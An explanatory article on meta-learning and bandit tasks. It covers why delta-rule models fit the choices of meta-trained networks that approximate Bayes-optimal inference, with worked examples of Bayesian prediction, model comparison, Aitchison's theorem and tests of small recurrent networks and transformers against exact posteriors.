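# Why learning-rate models fit Bayes-optimal, meta-trained networks, and what that says about the algorithm a transformer runs

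## Background: two descriptions of the same learner

In a two-armed bandit task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. Each machine pays out with a probability that the player does not know and can estimate only by playing it. Psychologists and neuroscientists use bandit tasks to study how people and animals learn from reward, and computer scientists use them to study algorithms that must explore while earning reward. Other versions have more machines, called "arms", or let the payout probabilities drift during play.

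In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a small neural network on this game. For each round of 100 pulls, they drew a new payout probability for each machine at random between 0 and 1. At each pull, the network received its last choice, the resulting reward, and the trial number. A standard reinforcement-learning procedure adjusted the network's weights (its connection strengths) over 20,000 rounds to increase the total reward. The researchers then froze the weights and ran the network on 300 new rounds. Within each round, it still learned which machine was better. It lost less reward than two well-known hand-designed algorithms, but more than the benchmark the researchers treated as optimal play. Without the reward input, it performed at chance.

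The weights stayed fixed during the test, so the learning must have happened in the network's internal activity. The network was recurrent, so it carried this activity from one step to the next, and each new choice and reward changed it. Improvement within one input sequence while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning. Meta-training, which came before the test, means training one network on many tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. The distribution these tasks are drawn from is called the task distribution, and here it is the random draw of two payout probabilities.

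The term "in-context learning" comes from work on large language models, which pick up a task from examples in their prompt. They can also play bandits. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, described four imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines, to Anthropic's language model Claude v1.3. Each prompt listed all the earlier results and asked which machine to play next. The model's choices improved over 96 visits, again with no change to its weights.

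One account of such a learner describes it as a Bayesian that updates beliefs about the machines, while another describes it as a simpler, habit-based learner that adjusts a running value up or down after each outcome.

### Beliefs about the machines

A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over what the world might be like before any evidence comes in. Write $\theta$ for the payout probability of one machine. In the game of Wang and colleagues the right prior is known exactly, because the researchers chose it: every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After some pulls, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior by weighting each possible value of $\theta$ according to how well it accounts for the results:

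$$p(\theta \mid \text{data}) = \frac{p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{\int p(\text{data} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\, d\theta}$$

To predict the next outcome, the learner averages over all values of $\theta$ with these weights. The result is the posterior predictive probability. For a machine that has won $w$ times and lost $l$ times, under the uniform prior, the integral has a simple answer:

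$$P(\text{win next}) = \frac{w + 1}{w + l + 2}$$

An untried machine gets 1/2, a machine with one win and no losses gets 2/3, and a machine with three wins and one loss gets 4/6, or 2/3 again. The formula uses only the counts of wins and losses, which statisticians call a sufficient statistic because the rest of the history adds nothing relevant to the prediction.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general form of this argument. A learner can be optimal only relative to a prior over problems, because no learning algorithm beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. If problems are drawn from that prior, Bayesian prediction assigns the highest average log probability to what actually happens. Training a network on many tasks with this score therefore rewards it for approaching the Bayesian prediction.

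Choosing which machine to pull takes more than predicting payout rates. Suppose that 90 pulls remain, that one machine has a well-tested payout rate of 0.55, and that the other is untried, with a predicted rate of 0.5. Pulling the untried machine slightly lowers the expected payout on that pull, but its rate may turn out to be 0.9, and the player would then benefit for the rest of the round. A Bayes-optimal policy accounts for this value of information and makes the choices that earn the most in total, averaged over the task distribution. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can compute that policy exactly except for a very limited set of bandits. This is much of the appeal of training a network to approximate it.

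### Values and prediction errors

The delta rule does without distributions. It keeps a single number $V$ for each machine, an estimate of what the machine pays. After a pull that brings reward $r$, it moves the estimate part of the way towards the outcome:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The difference $r - V$ is the prediction error, the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error that the rule adds to the value. Psychologists also call this the Rescorla-Wagner rule, after the researchers who proposed it in 1972 to explain conditioning in animals. In the usual version, the value of the unchosen machine does not change.

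A short calculation shows how close the two accounts' estimates can be. Suppose the first four pulls of one machine give win, win, loss, win. The Bayesian learner starts with the uniform prior, and the delta rule starts at 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.3.

| Pull | Outcome | Bayesian estimate | Delta-rule value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Win | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Win | 0.75 | 0.76 |
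| 3 | Loss | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 4 | Win | 0.67 | 0.67 |

After four pulls the estimates agree to two decimal places. They would not agree if the loss had come last. Three wins and a loss give the Bayesian learner 0.67 in any order, whereas the delta rule, which gives recent outcomes more weight, would end at 0.58. (If the learning rate may change from pull to pull, the gap can close altogether: *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) includes a minimal bandit task in which a delta rule with an adaptive rate reproduces the Bayesian expectation.)

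To get from values to choices, researchers usually add a softmax rule. For machines A and B it gives

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{\exp(\beta V_A)}{\exp(\beta V_A) + \exp(\beta V_B)}$$

The inverse temperature, $\beta$, sets how strictly choices follow the values. At $\beta = 0$ the learner picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it gets closer to always picking the higher value. With values of 0.67 and 0.50, the learner picks the better machine about 70% of the time when $\beta$ is 5 and about 97% of the time when $\beta$ is 20. The delta rule and softmax together have two free parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

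The delta rule only looks at the reward that has just arrived. That is enough for a bandit, where a pull does not change which machines will be on offer next. In chess or navigation a move may bring no reward at all and still matter a great deal for where it leads. Temporal-difference (TD) learning covers such cases by putting the estimated value of the next state into the target. In the notation used here, the error that Scholarpedia's *Temporal difference learning* defines is

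$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that sets how much future value counts. With $\gamma = 0$ the middle term vanishes and the delta rule is what remains.

### How researchers fit a model to choices

Nobody can read a learning rate off a person or a network directly. Researchers infer it from choices, by a procedure that Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, lay out for beginners. The researcher takes the recorded sequence of choices and rewards and walks through it one trial at a time. At each trial the model, given everything that really happened up to that point, assigns a probability to the choice that the learner then made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole sequence, and its logarithm is easier to handle:

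$$\ln L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(c_t \mid \text{choices and rewards before } t,\ \alpha, \beta)$$

A behavioural fit is a search for the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that maximise this sum. Some studies, including that of Schubert and colleagues, also add a mild preference for plausible parameter values.

For a sequence of 96 choices between two machines, a model that gives each choice a probability of 0.5 has a log-likelihood of $96 \ln 0.5$, about −66.5. A model that gave every actual choice a probability of 0.7 would score about −34.2. Adding parameters to a model can only improve its score, since a more flexible model can also fit chance patterns in one data set. Wilson and Collins give the extreme case of a model with one parameter per choice, which fits the data perfectly without explaining them.

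The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) is a common correction for this. It charges each model for its parameters:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln N - 2 \ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of choices, and the model with the lowest BIC wins. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a learner needs two learning rates, one for better-than-expected outcomes and one for worse-than-expected ones. With 96 choices the extra parameter costs $\ln 96$, about 4.6 points. It has to raise the log-likelihood by about 2.3 to earn its place, which in the example above means lifting the typical probability per choice from 0.700 to about 0.717. This is not a demanding test. A modest but consistent regularity in the choices will pass it, whatever its source.

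Schubert and colleagues also turn BIC scores into a probability for each model, dividing $\exp(-\text{BIC}/2)$ for that model by the sum of the same quantity over all the models compared. If only two models are compared and they differ by 5 points, the better one gets a probability of 0.92 whether both describe the choices well or badly. The probabilities also ignore any model left out of the comparison. Wilson and Collins call this the elephant in the room with all model comparison, because it finds only the best of the candidates and there are infinitely many others.

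For that reason they also insist on running the fitted model on its own to see whether it behaves like the learner. They retell an example from Palminteri and colleagues in which this check overturns the ranking of two models. A simulated reinforcement learner plays a game where the good machine turns bad halfway through. One model tends to repeat earlier choices and ignores reward, while the other repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. The repetition model fits better because learners who have found a good machine do repeat their choices, and the fitting procedure gives the model the learner's real choices at every step. When it plays by itself, the repetition model never reacts to the reversal. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), a critical evaluation of a language model that researchers had tuned to predict human choices, makes the same point with a repetition model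 that predicted choices reasonably well on a reversal task.

Even when the true model is among the candidates, the data may not be enough to identify it. Wilson and Collins simulated five models of bandit play, each for 1,000 trials, and checked how often BIC picked the model that had produced the data. When choices were allowed to be quite random, BIC correctly identified their most complex model, a mixture of the delta rule and a habit of repetition, only 30% of the time. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* reports something similar for Bayesian and delta-rule learners. In its simulations, the two could be reliably distinguished when decision noise was low to moderate, and the delta rule's learning rate could be recovered only when it was fairly small.

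### Function and algorithm

Even if a model fits very well, passes the forward simulation and beats every sensible rival, it still matters whether the result describes the learner's function or its algorithm. The function is the mapping from histories to outputs, for example from past choices and rewards to the probability of choosing machine A. The algorithm is the series of steps the learner uses to get from the history to the output, and many algorithms can compute the same function.

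The delta rule is itself an example. Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits*, unroll the recursion in order to make the fitting problem easier to solve. For a single machine that starts from a value of zero, their algebra gives

$$V_n = \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{n} (1 - \alpha)^{\,n-t}\, r_t$$

so that the value after $n$ pulls is a weighted sum of all past rewards, with weights that shrink geometrically into the past. One learner could store a single number and correct it after each outcome, forgetting the outcome itself. Another could keep the full list of outcomes and compute the weighted sum afresh each time, without ever forming a prediction error. The two would give the same value after every possible history. No set of choices, however large, could tell them apart, and a delta-rule model would fit both equally well. The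 point has some bite for a language model with all the earlier results in its prompt, since such a model has the full list available at every step.

Calling a network Bayes-optimal likewise describes how well its outputs score, but doesn't specify the steps that produce them. The network might store a full probability distribution over $\theta$ and update it after every pull, or it might keep two counts and divide.

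The two accounts of the trained network rest on different grounds. The Bayesian account follows from how the network was trained. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that if meta-training has converged to its optimum, the network mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. Anyone who accepts that training converged can reach this conclusion without examining the network's choices. The delta-rule account is based only on those choices. Researchers have fitted the delta rule to people's choices for decades and now fit it to language models too. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), for example, uses the same update and softmax.

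Schubert and colleagues apply both accounts to the same networks. They meta-train agents on bandit tasks, cite the proof that such agents become Bayes-optimal, and then fit the delta rule to the agents' choices. They find that the fitted values change more after good news than after bad news. An ideal reasoner with a uniform prior treats wins and losses symmetrically, and its estimates do not depend on the order of the outcomes. A delta rule with a fixed learning rate gives different estimates for different orders, and with two learning rates it also treats wins and losses differently by design. Yet the delta rule fits the agents' choices well, and there is also a good argument that meta-training makes the agents Bayes-optimal.

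## Why training on many tasks rewards Bayesian prediction

The argument that meta-training pushes a network towards Bayesian inference comes from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Binz and colleagues later gave a simpler version for psychologists. Both start with a network that only predicts, because prediction is easier to analyse than choice.

### Scoring a predictor over many tasks

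A researcher draws a hidden task $\theta$, such as a machine's payout probability, from the task distribution $p(\theta)$, and the task generates a sequence of observations, such as wins and losses. Before each observation, the network receives only the earlier ones, not $\theta$, and must assign a probability to every possible result.

The penalty is the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what then happened. A network that gives a win a probability of 0.8 pays 0.22 if the win comes and 1.61 if it does not. Write $q(x)$ for the probability that the network assigns to a whole sequence $x$, which is the product of its step-by-step probabilities. Its expected loss over the task distribution is

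$$\sum_\theta p(\theta) \sum_x p(x \mid \theta)\,[-\log q(x)]$$

Since $q(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$, summing the other two factors over tasks gives the mixture $p(x) = \sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)$, the probability of the sequence averaged over all tasks. The loss is then the cross-entropy between $p$ and $q$, and a standard result in information theory is that $q = p$ minimises it.

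Ortega and colleagues warn against reading a mixture as a fixed average that cannot adapt. For the slot machine with a uniform prior, the mixture gives the sequence win, win, loss, win a probability of 1/20, which equals $1/2 \times 2/3 \times 1/4 \times 3/5$. Each factor is the Bayesian probability of that step's outcome, given the counts of earlier wins and losses. A network that matches the mixture on whole sequences therefore has to update its predictions as evidence comes in.

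### Aitchison's theorem

The same result holds one step at a time. The statistician John Aitchison proved in 1975 that, among all ways of turning a history into a probability distribution for the next observation, the posterior predictive has the lowest expected log-loss. The proof, which Binz and colleagues reproduce, is short. Let $h$ be the history, $x$ the next observation, $p(x \mid h)$ the posterior predictive and $r(x \mid h)$ any rival. The average advantage of the posterior predictive over the rival is

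$$\sum_\theta \sum_h \sum_x p(\theta)\,p(h \mid \theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)\,\log \frac{p(x \mid h)}{r(x \mid h)}$$

Bayes' rule allows us to replace $p(\theta)\,p(h \mid \theta)$ with $p(h)\,p(\theta \mid h)$. The logarithm does not contain $\theta$, so the sum over $\theta$ applies only to $p(x \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid h)$, and the result of that sum is $p(x \mid h)$ by definition. What is left is

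$$\sum_h p(h) \sum_x p(x \mid h)\,\log \frac{p(x \mid h)}{r(x \mid h)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra log-loss from predicting with $r$ when the outcomes follow $p$. It cannot be negative. Because $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$, the sum of $p \log(r/p)$ is at most the sum of $r - p$, which is at most zero. The divergence is zero only when $r = p$ for every possible observation. So no predictor has a lower average log-loss than the posterior predictive, and any predictor that differs from it on at least one possible history has a higher one.

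A network's extra loss depends on the divergence between its predictions and the Bayesian ones, and small differences add very little. After a single win from an untried machine, the Bayesian prediction is 0.667. A network that ignores the win and stays at 0.5 has an average extra log-loss of 0.057 on the next observation. The delta rule with a learning rate of 0.3 predicts 0.65, and its extra loss is only 0.0006. It does worse after three wins followed by a loss, where it predicts 0.58 and its extra loss is about 0.016. The optimum is unique, but the loss is nearly flat around it, so a learner that approximates the Bayesian predictions closely has little extra loss.

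Binz and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a biologist who has measured three members of a new insect species at 16, 12 and 15 cm. Across species, mean lengths follow a normal distribution around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The posterior predictive distribution for the next insect's length has a mean of 13.8 cm and a standard deviation of 2.3 cm. Predicting with the average of the three measurements, 14.3 cm, and the known standard deviation of 2 cm would treat the species' mean as known when the biologist has only estimated it. The statistician Kuboki notes that such plug-in predictions can seriously underestimate how much the next observation will vary.

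The Bayesian predictor also has a guarantee on each individual task, provided the prior gives that task positive probability. The mixture contains the true task with weight $p(\theta^*)$, so it gives any sequence at least $p(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the true task gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian predictor's total extra loss, compared with a predictor told the task in advance, is at most $-\log p(\theta^*)$. With ten equally likely tasks, that is 2.3 nats for a sequence of any length. Ortega and colleagues state the bound per observation, so it shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of observations.

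### From the theorem to a trained network

A network can be trained without computing these expectations, because the average loss over sampled sequences approximates the expected loss. The researcher repeatedly draws a task, generates a sequence from it, and adds up the network's log-loss, while gradient descent adjusts the weights. Binz and colleagues say the whole procedure takes about 30 lines of code.

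This training teaches Bayesian updating through the statistics of its samples, although it includes no Bayesian calculation. Machines with high payout rates produce the opening win, win, loss more often than machines with low ones, so they are over-represented among the training rounds that begin this way, by exactly the factor that Bayes' rule would give them. Across these rounds the fourth outcome is a win three-fifths of the time, which is the posterior predictive probability. The network only has to learn what tends to follow each history. Ortega and colleagues describe this as turning probabilistic inference into a regression problem, with the inference done in advance, during training.

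To meta-train a network, a researcher needs samples from the task distribution but no formula for it. Binz and colleagues point out that a large database of insect measurements would be enough to meta-train a predictor, even if nobody could write down the prior over species or the many influences on an individual's length.

The recurrent network starts every sequence from the same memory state and updates that state with each observation. For its predictions to be optimal, the memory must hold a sufficient statistic of everything observed so far. For coin tosses, Ortega and colleagues draw the smallest machine that meets this requirement. Each of its states is a pair of counts, heads and tails, so the sequences heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same state. They found a similar lattice of states in the memory of a small trained network.

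### When the learner acts for reward

When the learner also chooses, its choices determine what evidence arrives, and log-loss on the next observation no longer measures success. In symbols, the Bayes-optimal policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta)} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t \right]$$

where $H$ is the number of pulls in the round.

A two-pull game shows how this policy trades exploration against exploitation. One machine pays out with a known probability of 0.55. The other is untried, with a uniform prior and a predicted rate of 0.5. With one pull left, the known machine is the better choice. With two left, playing the known machine twice earns 1.10 on average. Trying the new machine first earns 0.5 on average. If it wins, its predicted rate rises to 0.667 and the player stays with it. If it loses, the player switches to the known machine. The expected total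 is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.667 + 0.5 \times 0.55$, or about 1.108, so the new machine is the better first pull even though its expected immediate payout is lower.

The same reasoning works for longer games, but the number of histories to consider grows quickly. When the arms are independent and future rewards are discounted at a constant rate, the Gittins index provides an exact shortcut. An arm's index is the guaranteed payment per pull that would make a player indifferent between taking that payment from now on and playing the arm at least once, with the right to switch to the payment at any later time. The optimal policy calculates the index for each arm separately and always pulls the arm with the highest one.

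The untried machine in the two-pull game has a similar break-even payment of about 0.556, so it beats a sure 0.55. *The Gittins Index* (2025), a paper on using the index as a general design principle, describes the idea as comparing each stochastic option with an equivalent deterministic one. It also reports that Tor Lattimore calls this setting the "miraculous case", because optimal policies are intractable in more general situations. For instance, if the arms are correlated, pulling one gives information about another, which an index calculated for each arm alone leaves out.

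Meta-training avoids the calculation by searching for the policy directly. In the procedure Ortega and colleagues describe, the network estimates the value of each action and chooses through a softmax. Its choices are almost random at first, and training slowly raises the inverse temperature so that the network tries many branches before it settles on a policy. The weight updates reduce a squared temporal-difference error.

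In this account, the training procedure uses prediction errors to change the weights, but the trained network need not use them to learn. Binz and colleagues similarly argue that a network trained by gradient descent need not learn in a way that resembles gradient descent.

### Capacity and optimisation

The conclusion depends on the network being able to represent the optimal solution. Binz and colleagues think this is the less worrying condition, because a sufficiently wide neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Memory can still be a constraint. In the 100-pull game of Wang and colleagues, each pull has four possible results, so there are $4^{100}$ possible histories by the end of the round. The task is manageable because the network only needs the number of wins and losses on each of the two machines, and those four counts have only 176,851 possible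 combinations. When every difference between histories matters, the number of cases the network has to distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, as Ortega and colleagues note.

Researchers have also restricted capacity on purpose. Binz and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Dasgupta and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden unit on probability problems. The network reproduced several known human biases, including base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to how common something was before the evidence came in. It fell short of Bayesian inference despite having the same kind of training as an unrestricted network.

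Training must also find the optimum, which is harder to ensure. Binz and colleagues know of no theorem that guarantees it. They report that similar procedures often produce networks that closely approximate Bayesian inference on simple problems, but they cite a 2021 case in which meta-training failed to find the Bayes-optimal solution. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training reaches the minimum, and say this depends on the shape of the loss surface, the optimiser and the memory capacity, among other things.

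The loss is nearly flat around the optimum, which makes this worse. A network whose predictions are off by one or two percentage points has little left to gain, and sampling noise in training can easily hide that gain. It is also hard to check whether a network has reached the optimum. Binz and colleagues could compare the network with the exact answer for the insect problem, but for most problems where meta-training is attractive, there is no exact answer to compare it with, and a loss that has stopped falling may not have reached its minimum.

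### Training tasks and test tasks

A learner is optimal only for the distribution of tasks it was trained on, so the test tasks have to come from that distribution. Binz and colleagues give the example that a network trained to predict insect lengths will not find its way through a maze. Smaller mismatches matter too. Suppose one network trains on machines whose payout probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and another on machines with probabilities uniform between 0.4 and 0.6. After ten wins in a row, the Bayesian probability of another win is 0.92 for the first network and 0.55 for the second.

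Neither answer is a mistake. Given its training, the second network was reasonable to treat ten wins as luck. But if the machine pays out 90% of the time, the network's prediction is poor and will stay poor no matter how many wins follow, because no task in its training distribution has a rate above 0.6. Ortega and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the true process is one of the hypotheses included in training.

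The Bayesian answer is still well defined under a mismatch like this. The prior is wrong for the test, but a researcher who knows the training distribution can calculate what the network should output. This is much harder for next-token pretraining on text, where nobody chose the training distribution as a set of tasks. A later section covers whether the argument applies there at all.

### Changing what training rewards

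Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same tasks, can learn different policies if they are scored differently. In an example from Ortega and colleagues, a researcher shows the network which action an expert who knew $\theta$ would take, and scores the network by log-loss on that action instead of by reward. By the theorem, the best network outputs the posterior probability of each expert action. A player that samples its choices from those probabilities is doing Thompson sampling, which picks each option with the probability that it is the best one.

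In the two-pull game, the untried machine has a 45% chance of being better than the known one, so a Thompson sampler tries it 45% of the time, whether one or two pulls remain. The Bayes-optimal player always tries it when two pulls remain and never when only one does. Both policies use the same posterior, so knowing that a network tracks that posterior isn't enough to predict how it will explore.

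Bayes-optimal players have a particular attitude to uncertainty, which follows from the objective. They care about average reward and not about its spread, and they treat an option they know nothing about as if its odds were known. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, changed the training procedure to see whether they could produce learners with other attitudes. To make agents sensitive to risk, they let the training environment lean for or against the agent. After each action, the simulation drew several possible outcomes and picked one with a weight proportional to $\exp(\beta V)$, where $V$ is the agent's own estimate of the outcome's value. To a first approximation, an action then has the value

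$$Q(a) \approx \mathbb{E}[V] + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}[V]$$

so that a negative $\beta$ penalises spread and a positive one rewards it. An even gamble between +1 and −1 is worth 0 to a Bayes-optimal player. With $\beta = -0.5$ its value under the tilted odds falls to about −0.46, and a certain 0 becomes preferable.

They tested this on a choice between two urns of ten marbles, with green worth +1, red −1 and white nothing. One urn held only white marbles and the other held a mixture. With $\beta$ at −1, the trained agents mostly chose the safe, all-white urn, and they moved towards the mixed one as $\beta$ rose. With $\beta$ at 0, which is ordinary meta-training, the agents were close to risk-neutral, but not quite. The researchers suspect the gap comes from noise in gradient training or from a known tendency of reinforcement learning to overestimate values. The gap is a small example of the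 optimisation problem in a very simple task.

These agents still maximise their average reward, but they earned it in a training environment that was more or less favourable to them than the test. The result can equally be described as a mismatch between training and test tasks. Under either description, a researcher who looked only at the fair urns would find that the agents depart systematically from the Bayes-optimal choice.

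Ambiguity, where the odds themselves are unknown, needed a different method. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained 20 agents on urns with red, white and green marbles. They then trained another policy that received only the average and spread of the 20 agents' value estimates for each option. Its training also included blue marbles, which the 20 agents had never encountered and disagreed about. When blue marbles lost money in training, the combined system learned to avoid options on which the agents disagreed, and when they paid well, it learned to seek such options. At test time it treated yellow marbles, which no part of the system had encountered, the same way.

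Grau-Moya and colleagues, using an argument from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, argue that a pessimistic prior cannot explain an aversion to unknown odds. A player might prefer the urn with known contents when green pays because they suspect the other urn is mostly red. If red pays instead, they should choose the unknown urn for the same reason. Ellsberg argued that people stay with the known urn in both cases, and no single prior produces that pattern.

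### What the theorem leaves open

Even if every premise holds, the theorem determines only the network's function, not its algorithm, and only for histories that can occur in training. Ortega and colleagues note that the training objective does not favour the smallest possible set of memory states, and that training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can end up with different memory states. An optimal network must give the same prediction after win, win, loss, win as after loss, win, win, win, but its internal states after the two histories may differ, as long as all later predictions agree.

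Training on reward constrains a network less than training on prediction does. An optimal network must make the choices that earn the most, but when two choices are equally good, it can make either. For example, two untried machines with the same prior are exactly tied, so a network that always starts with the left one is as optimal as one that starts at random. The network also does not have to produce payout probabilities, because only its choices affect the score.

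The theorem does not constrain what a network does on histories outside its training. Some histories are missing because the trained policy avoids them. If a network never goes back to a machine after four early losses, the later part of its training contains hardly any histories in which it did, so the theorem does not cover its choices when an experimenter forces it to go back. Other histories can occur but almost never do. On machines with payout rates between 0.4 and 0.6, ten wins in a row come up about once in 600 rounds, so a bad prediction at that point adds very little to the average loss.

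Sequence length matters in the same way. Suppose two networks trained on sequences of ten coin tosses both make the Bayes-optimal prediction for every toss, so their outputs on those sequences are identical. One keeps running counts of heads and tails and calculates its predictions from them. The other has memorised the right prediction for each of the 55 pairs of counts that can come up before the tenth toss. On the eleventh toss, the first network can use the same calculation, but the second has no stored prediction to use.

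## How closely trained networks match the optimal learner

The argument for meta-training describes what a perfectly trained network would output. To check it on real networks, researchers need tasks whose Bayesian answer they can calculate exactly. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, collected 14 such tasks, trained networks on each, and compared the networks' outputs and memory states with those of the exact solution.

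### Fourteen tasks with exact answers

Ten of the 14 tasks involved only prediction. The network received up to 20 draws from a hidden source and gave a probability for the next one. The sources were coins, three-sided dice, normally distributed numbers and exponentially distributed numbers, each with two or three different priors. One coin task drew the bias uniformly between 0 and 1, and another favoured coins that rarely land heads. The other four tasks were two-armed bandits of 20 pulls, two with win-or-lose payoffs and two with normally distributed payoffs. In every task, the exact learner only has to store a few numbers, such as the counts of heads and tails.

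The networks were long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a recurrent type with learned gates that control what enters and leaves memory. The memory state held 64 numbers for the prediction tasks and 512 for the bandits. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task, each from different random starting weights.

For the prediction tasks, they gave the network and the exact Bayesian predictor the same observations and added up the KL divergence between their predictions over the episode:

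$$d = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{20} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_t^{\text{opt}} \,\|\, \pi_t^{\text{net}}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of test episodes, 500, and the two $\pi_t$ are the predictions at step $t$. The result is an estimate of the network's extra log-loss over an episode.

Bandits needed a different measure because several policies can be equally good. Mikulik and colleagues compared the rewards instead:

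$$d = \left| \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{t=1}^{20} \left(r_t^{\text{opt}} - r_t^{\text{net}}\right) \right|$$

No policy earns more on average than the optimal one, so a true distance of zero would mean that the network's policy is also optimal. A small distance is weaker evidence, because a network could explore quite differently from the optimal player and still earn nearly the same reward. In the two-pull game described earlier, a player who never tries the unknown machine gives up only 0.008 of a win.

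The reference player for the bandit tasks is also slightly suboptimal. Mikulik and colleagues built it from Gittins indices with a discount factor of 0.95. Binz and Endres (2019) point out in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* that these indices are optimal for discounted play that never ends, but Mikulik and colleagues' episodes stopped after 20 pulls.

By both measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the optimal learners. The ten training runs differed early on and then converged on the same behaviour. The networks also stayed close to the optimal learner in 30-step episodes, although they had trained on only 20 steps, so they could not merely have stored the right answer for each 20-step history.

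### The simulation test

Mikulik and colleagues also tested whether the networks worked like the optimal learner internally, using a method from theoretical computer science that treats each learner as a machine with a state. Each input updates the state, and an output function turns the state into a prediction or a choice. For the optimal coin predictor, the state is the counts of heads and tails.

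Machine M simulates machine N if every state of N can be mapped to a state of M so that corresponding states give the same output and still correspond after both machines receive any further input. Mikulik and colleagues count two machines as computationally equivalent if each simulates the other.

Nobody can check every state of a network whose memory holds continuous numbers, so they used an approximate version:

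1. They gave both learners the same inputs and recorded their states. In the bandits, the trained network played and the optimal player received the same choices and rewards.
2. They reduced the network's state to the few directions in which it varied most, keeping as many numbers as the optimal learner needs, which is between two and four. In the trained networks these directions accounted for 88% to 97% of the variance.
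3. They trained a separate small network to map one learner's states to the other's, using 500 episodes. On 500 new episodes they measured how far the mapped states landed from the real ones. This is the state distance.
4. They placed the mapped state in the second learner, calculated its output, and compared this with the output of the first learner. This is the output distance.

Both distances were close to zero when the network's states were mapped to the optimal learner's, so the optimal learner simulates the network well. When the mapping went the other way, the output distance was sometimes clearly above zero.

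Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain more information than they need, which training does not penalise, as Ortega and colleagues had noted. A network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the optimal learner is in the same state after both. It is easy to map the network's two states to that one state, but no function can map the one state back to both. At best, the reverse map gives a compromise between the two, and the network's output from that compromise may be wrong.

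The method may also contribute to the gap. To place a state in the network, Mikulik and colleagues set the two to four main directions from the map and fixed all the others at their average values. If the network's output depends on any of those other directions, the test will show a mismatch even where the map is good.

In the bandit tasks, untrained networks with random weights also had low state distances, often no higher than those of the trained networks. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a "reservoir effect", in which a large random recurrent network tends to reach a different state for each input history, so its state effectively records all the inputs. The mapping network can then compute the win and loss counts from that state.

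A low state distance shows only that the counts can be recovered from the network's memory. An untrained network meets that condition even though it has learned nothing about bandits. Trained networks differ because their outputs also match the optimal learner's. Even together, the two distances do not show that a network keeps counts. A network that stored the whole history and computed the counts only when it needed an output would pass in the same direction as the trained networks. The paper's title, which says that the agents "implement" Bayes-optimal ones, claims more than these results show.

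### Small transformers against exact posteriors

Language models are transformers, which, unlike recurrent networks, have no running memory state. At each position, an operation called attention selects and combines information from all earlier positions. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained small transformers on several tasks where they could calculate the exact posterior.

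In one task, each sequence follows a new, hidden one-to-one code between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The network receives input-output pairs one at a time and must predict the output for the next input. The exact answer gives equal probability to every output not yet used, so at the fifth input each of the 16 remaining outputs has a probability of 1/16. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible codes, so the network cannot have memorised them.

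Agarwal and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty at each step as the entropy of its prediction. For scale, 16 equally likely options have an entropy of 4 bits. For a transformer with 2.67 million parameters, the entropy differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits on average. Because two different distributions can have the same entropy, the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the predicted and exact distributions, which was 0.0008 nats for inputs that had not come up before.

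Their second task used a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state jumps at random between five values and emits a symbol at each step. Each sequence began with the jump and emission probabilities, so the network only had to track the hidden state. At each step, the exact method updates the probability of each state using the jump probabilities, then reweights it by how likely that state was to emit the new symbol. On sequences of the training length, the transformer's entropy differed from the exact value by only 0.000075 bits.

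That is the best case. In a separate comparison of architectures, another transformer of nearly the same size was off by 0.049 bits on the same task, about 650 times as much. The paper also gives a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018 for this task, which cannot both be averages over the same predictions. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Pinsker's inequality limits it to the square root of half the KL divergence, or about 0.007 here.

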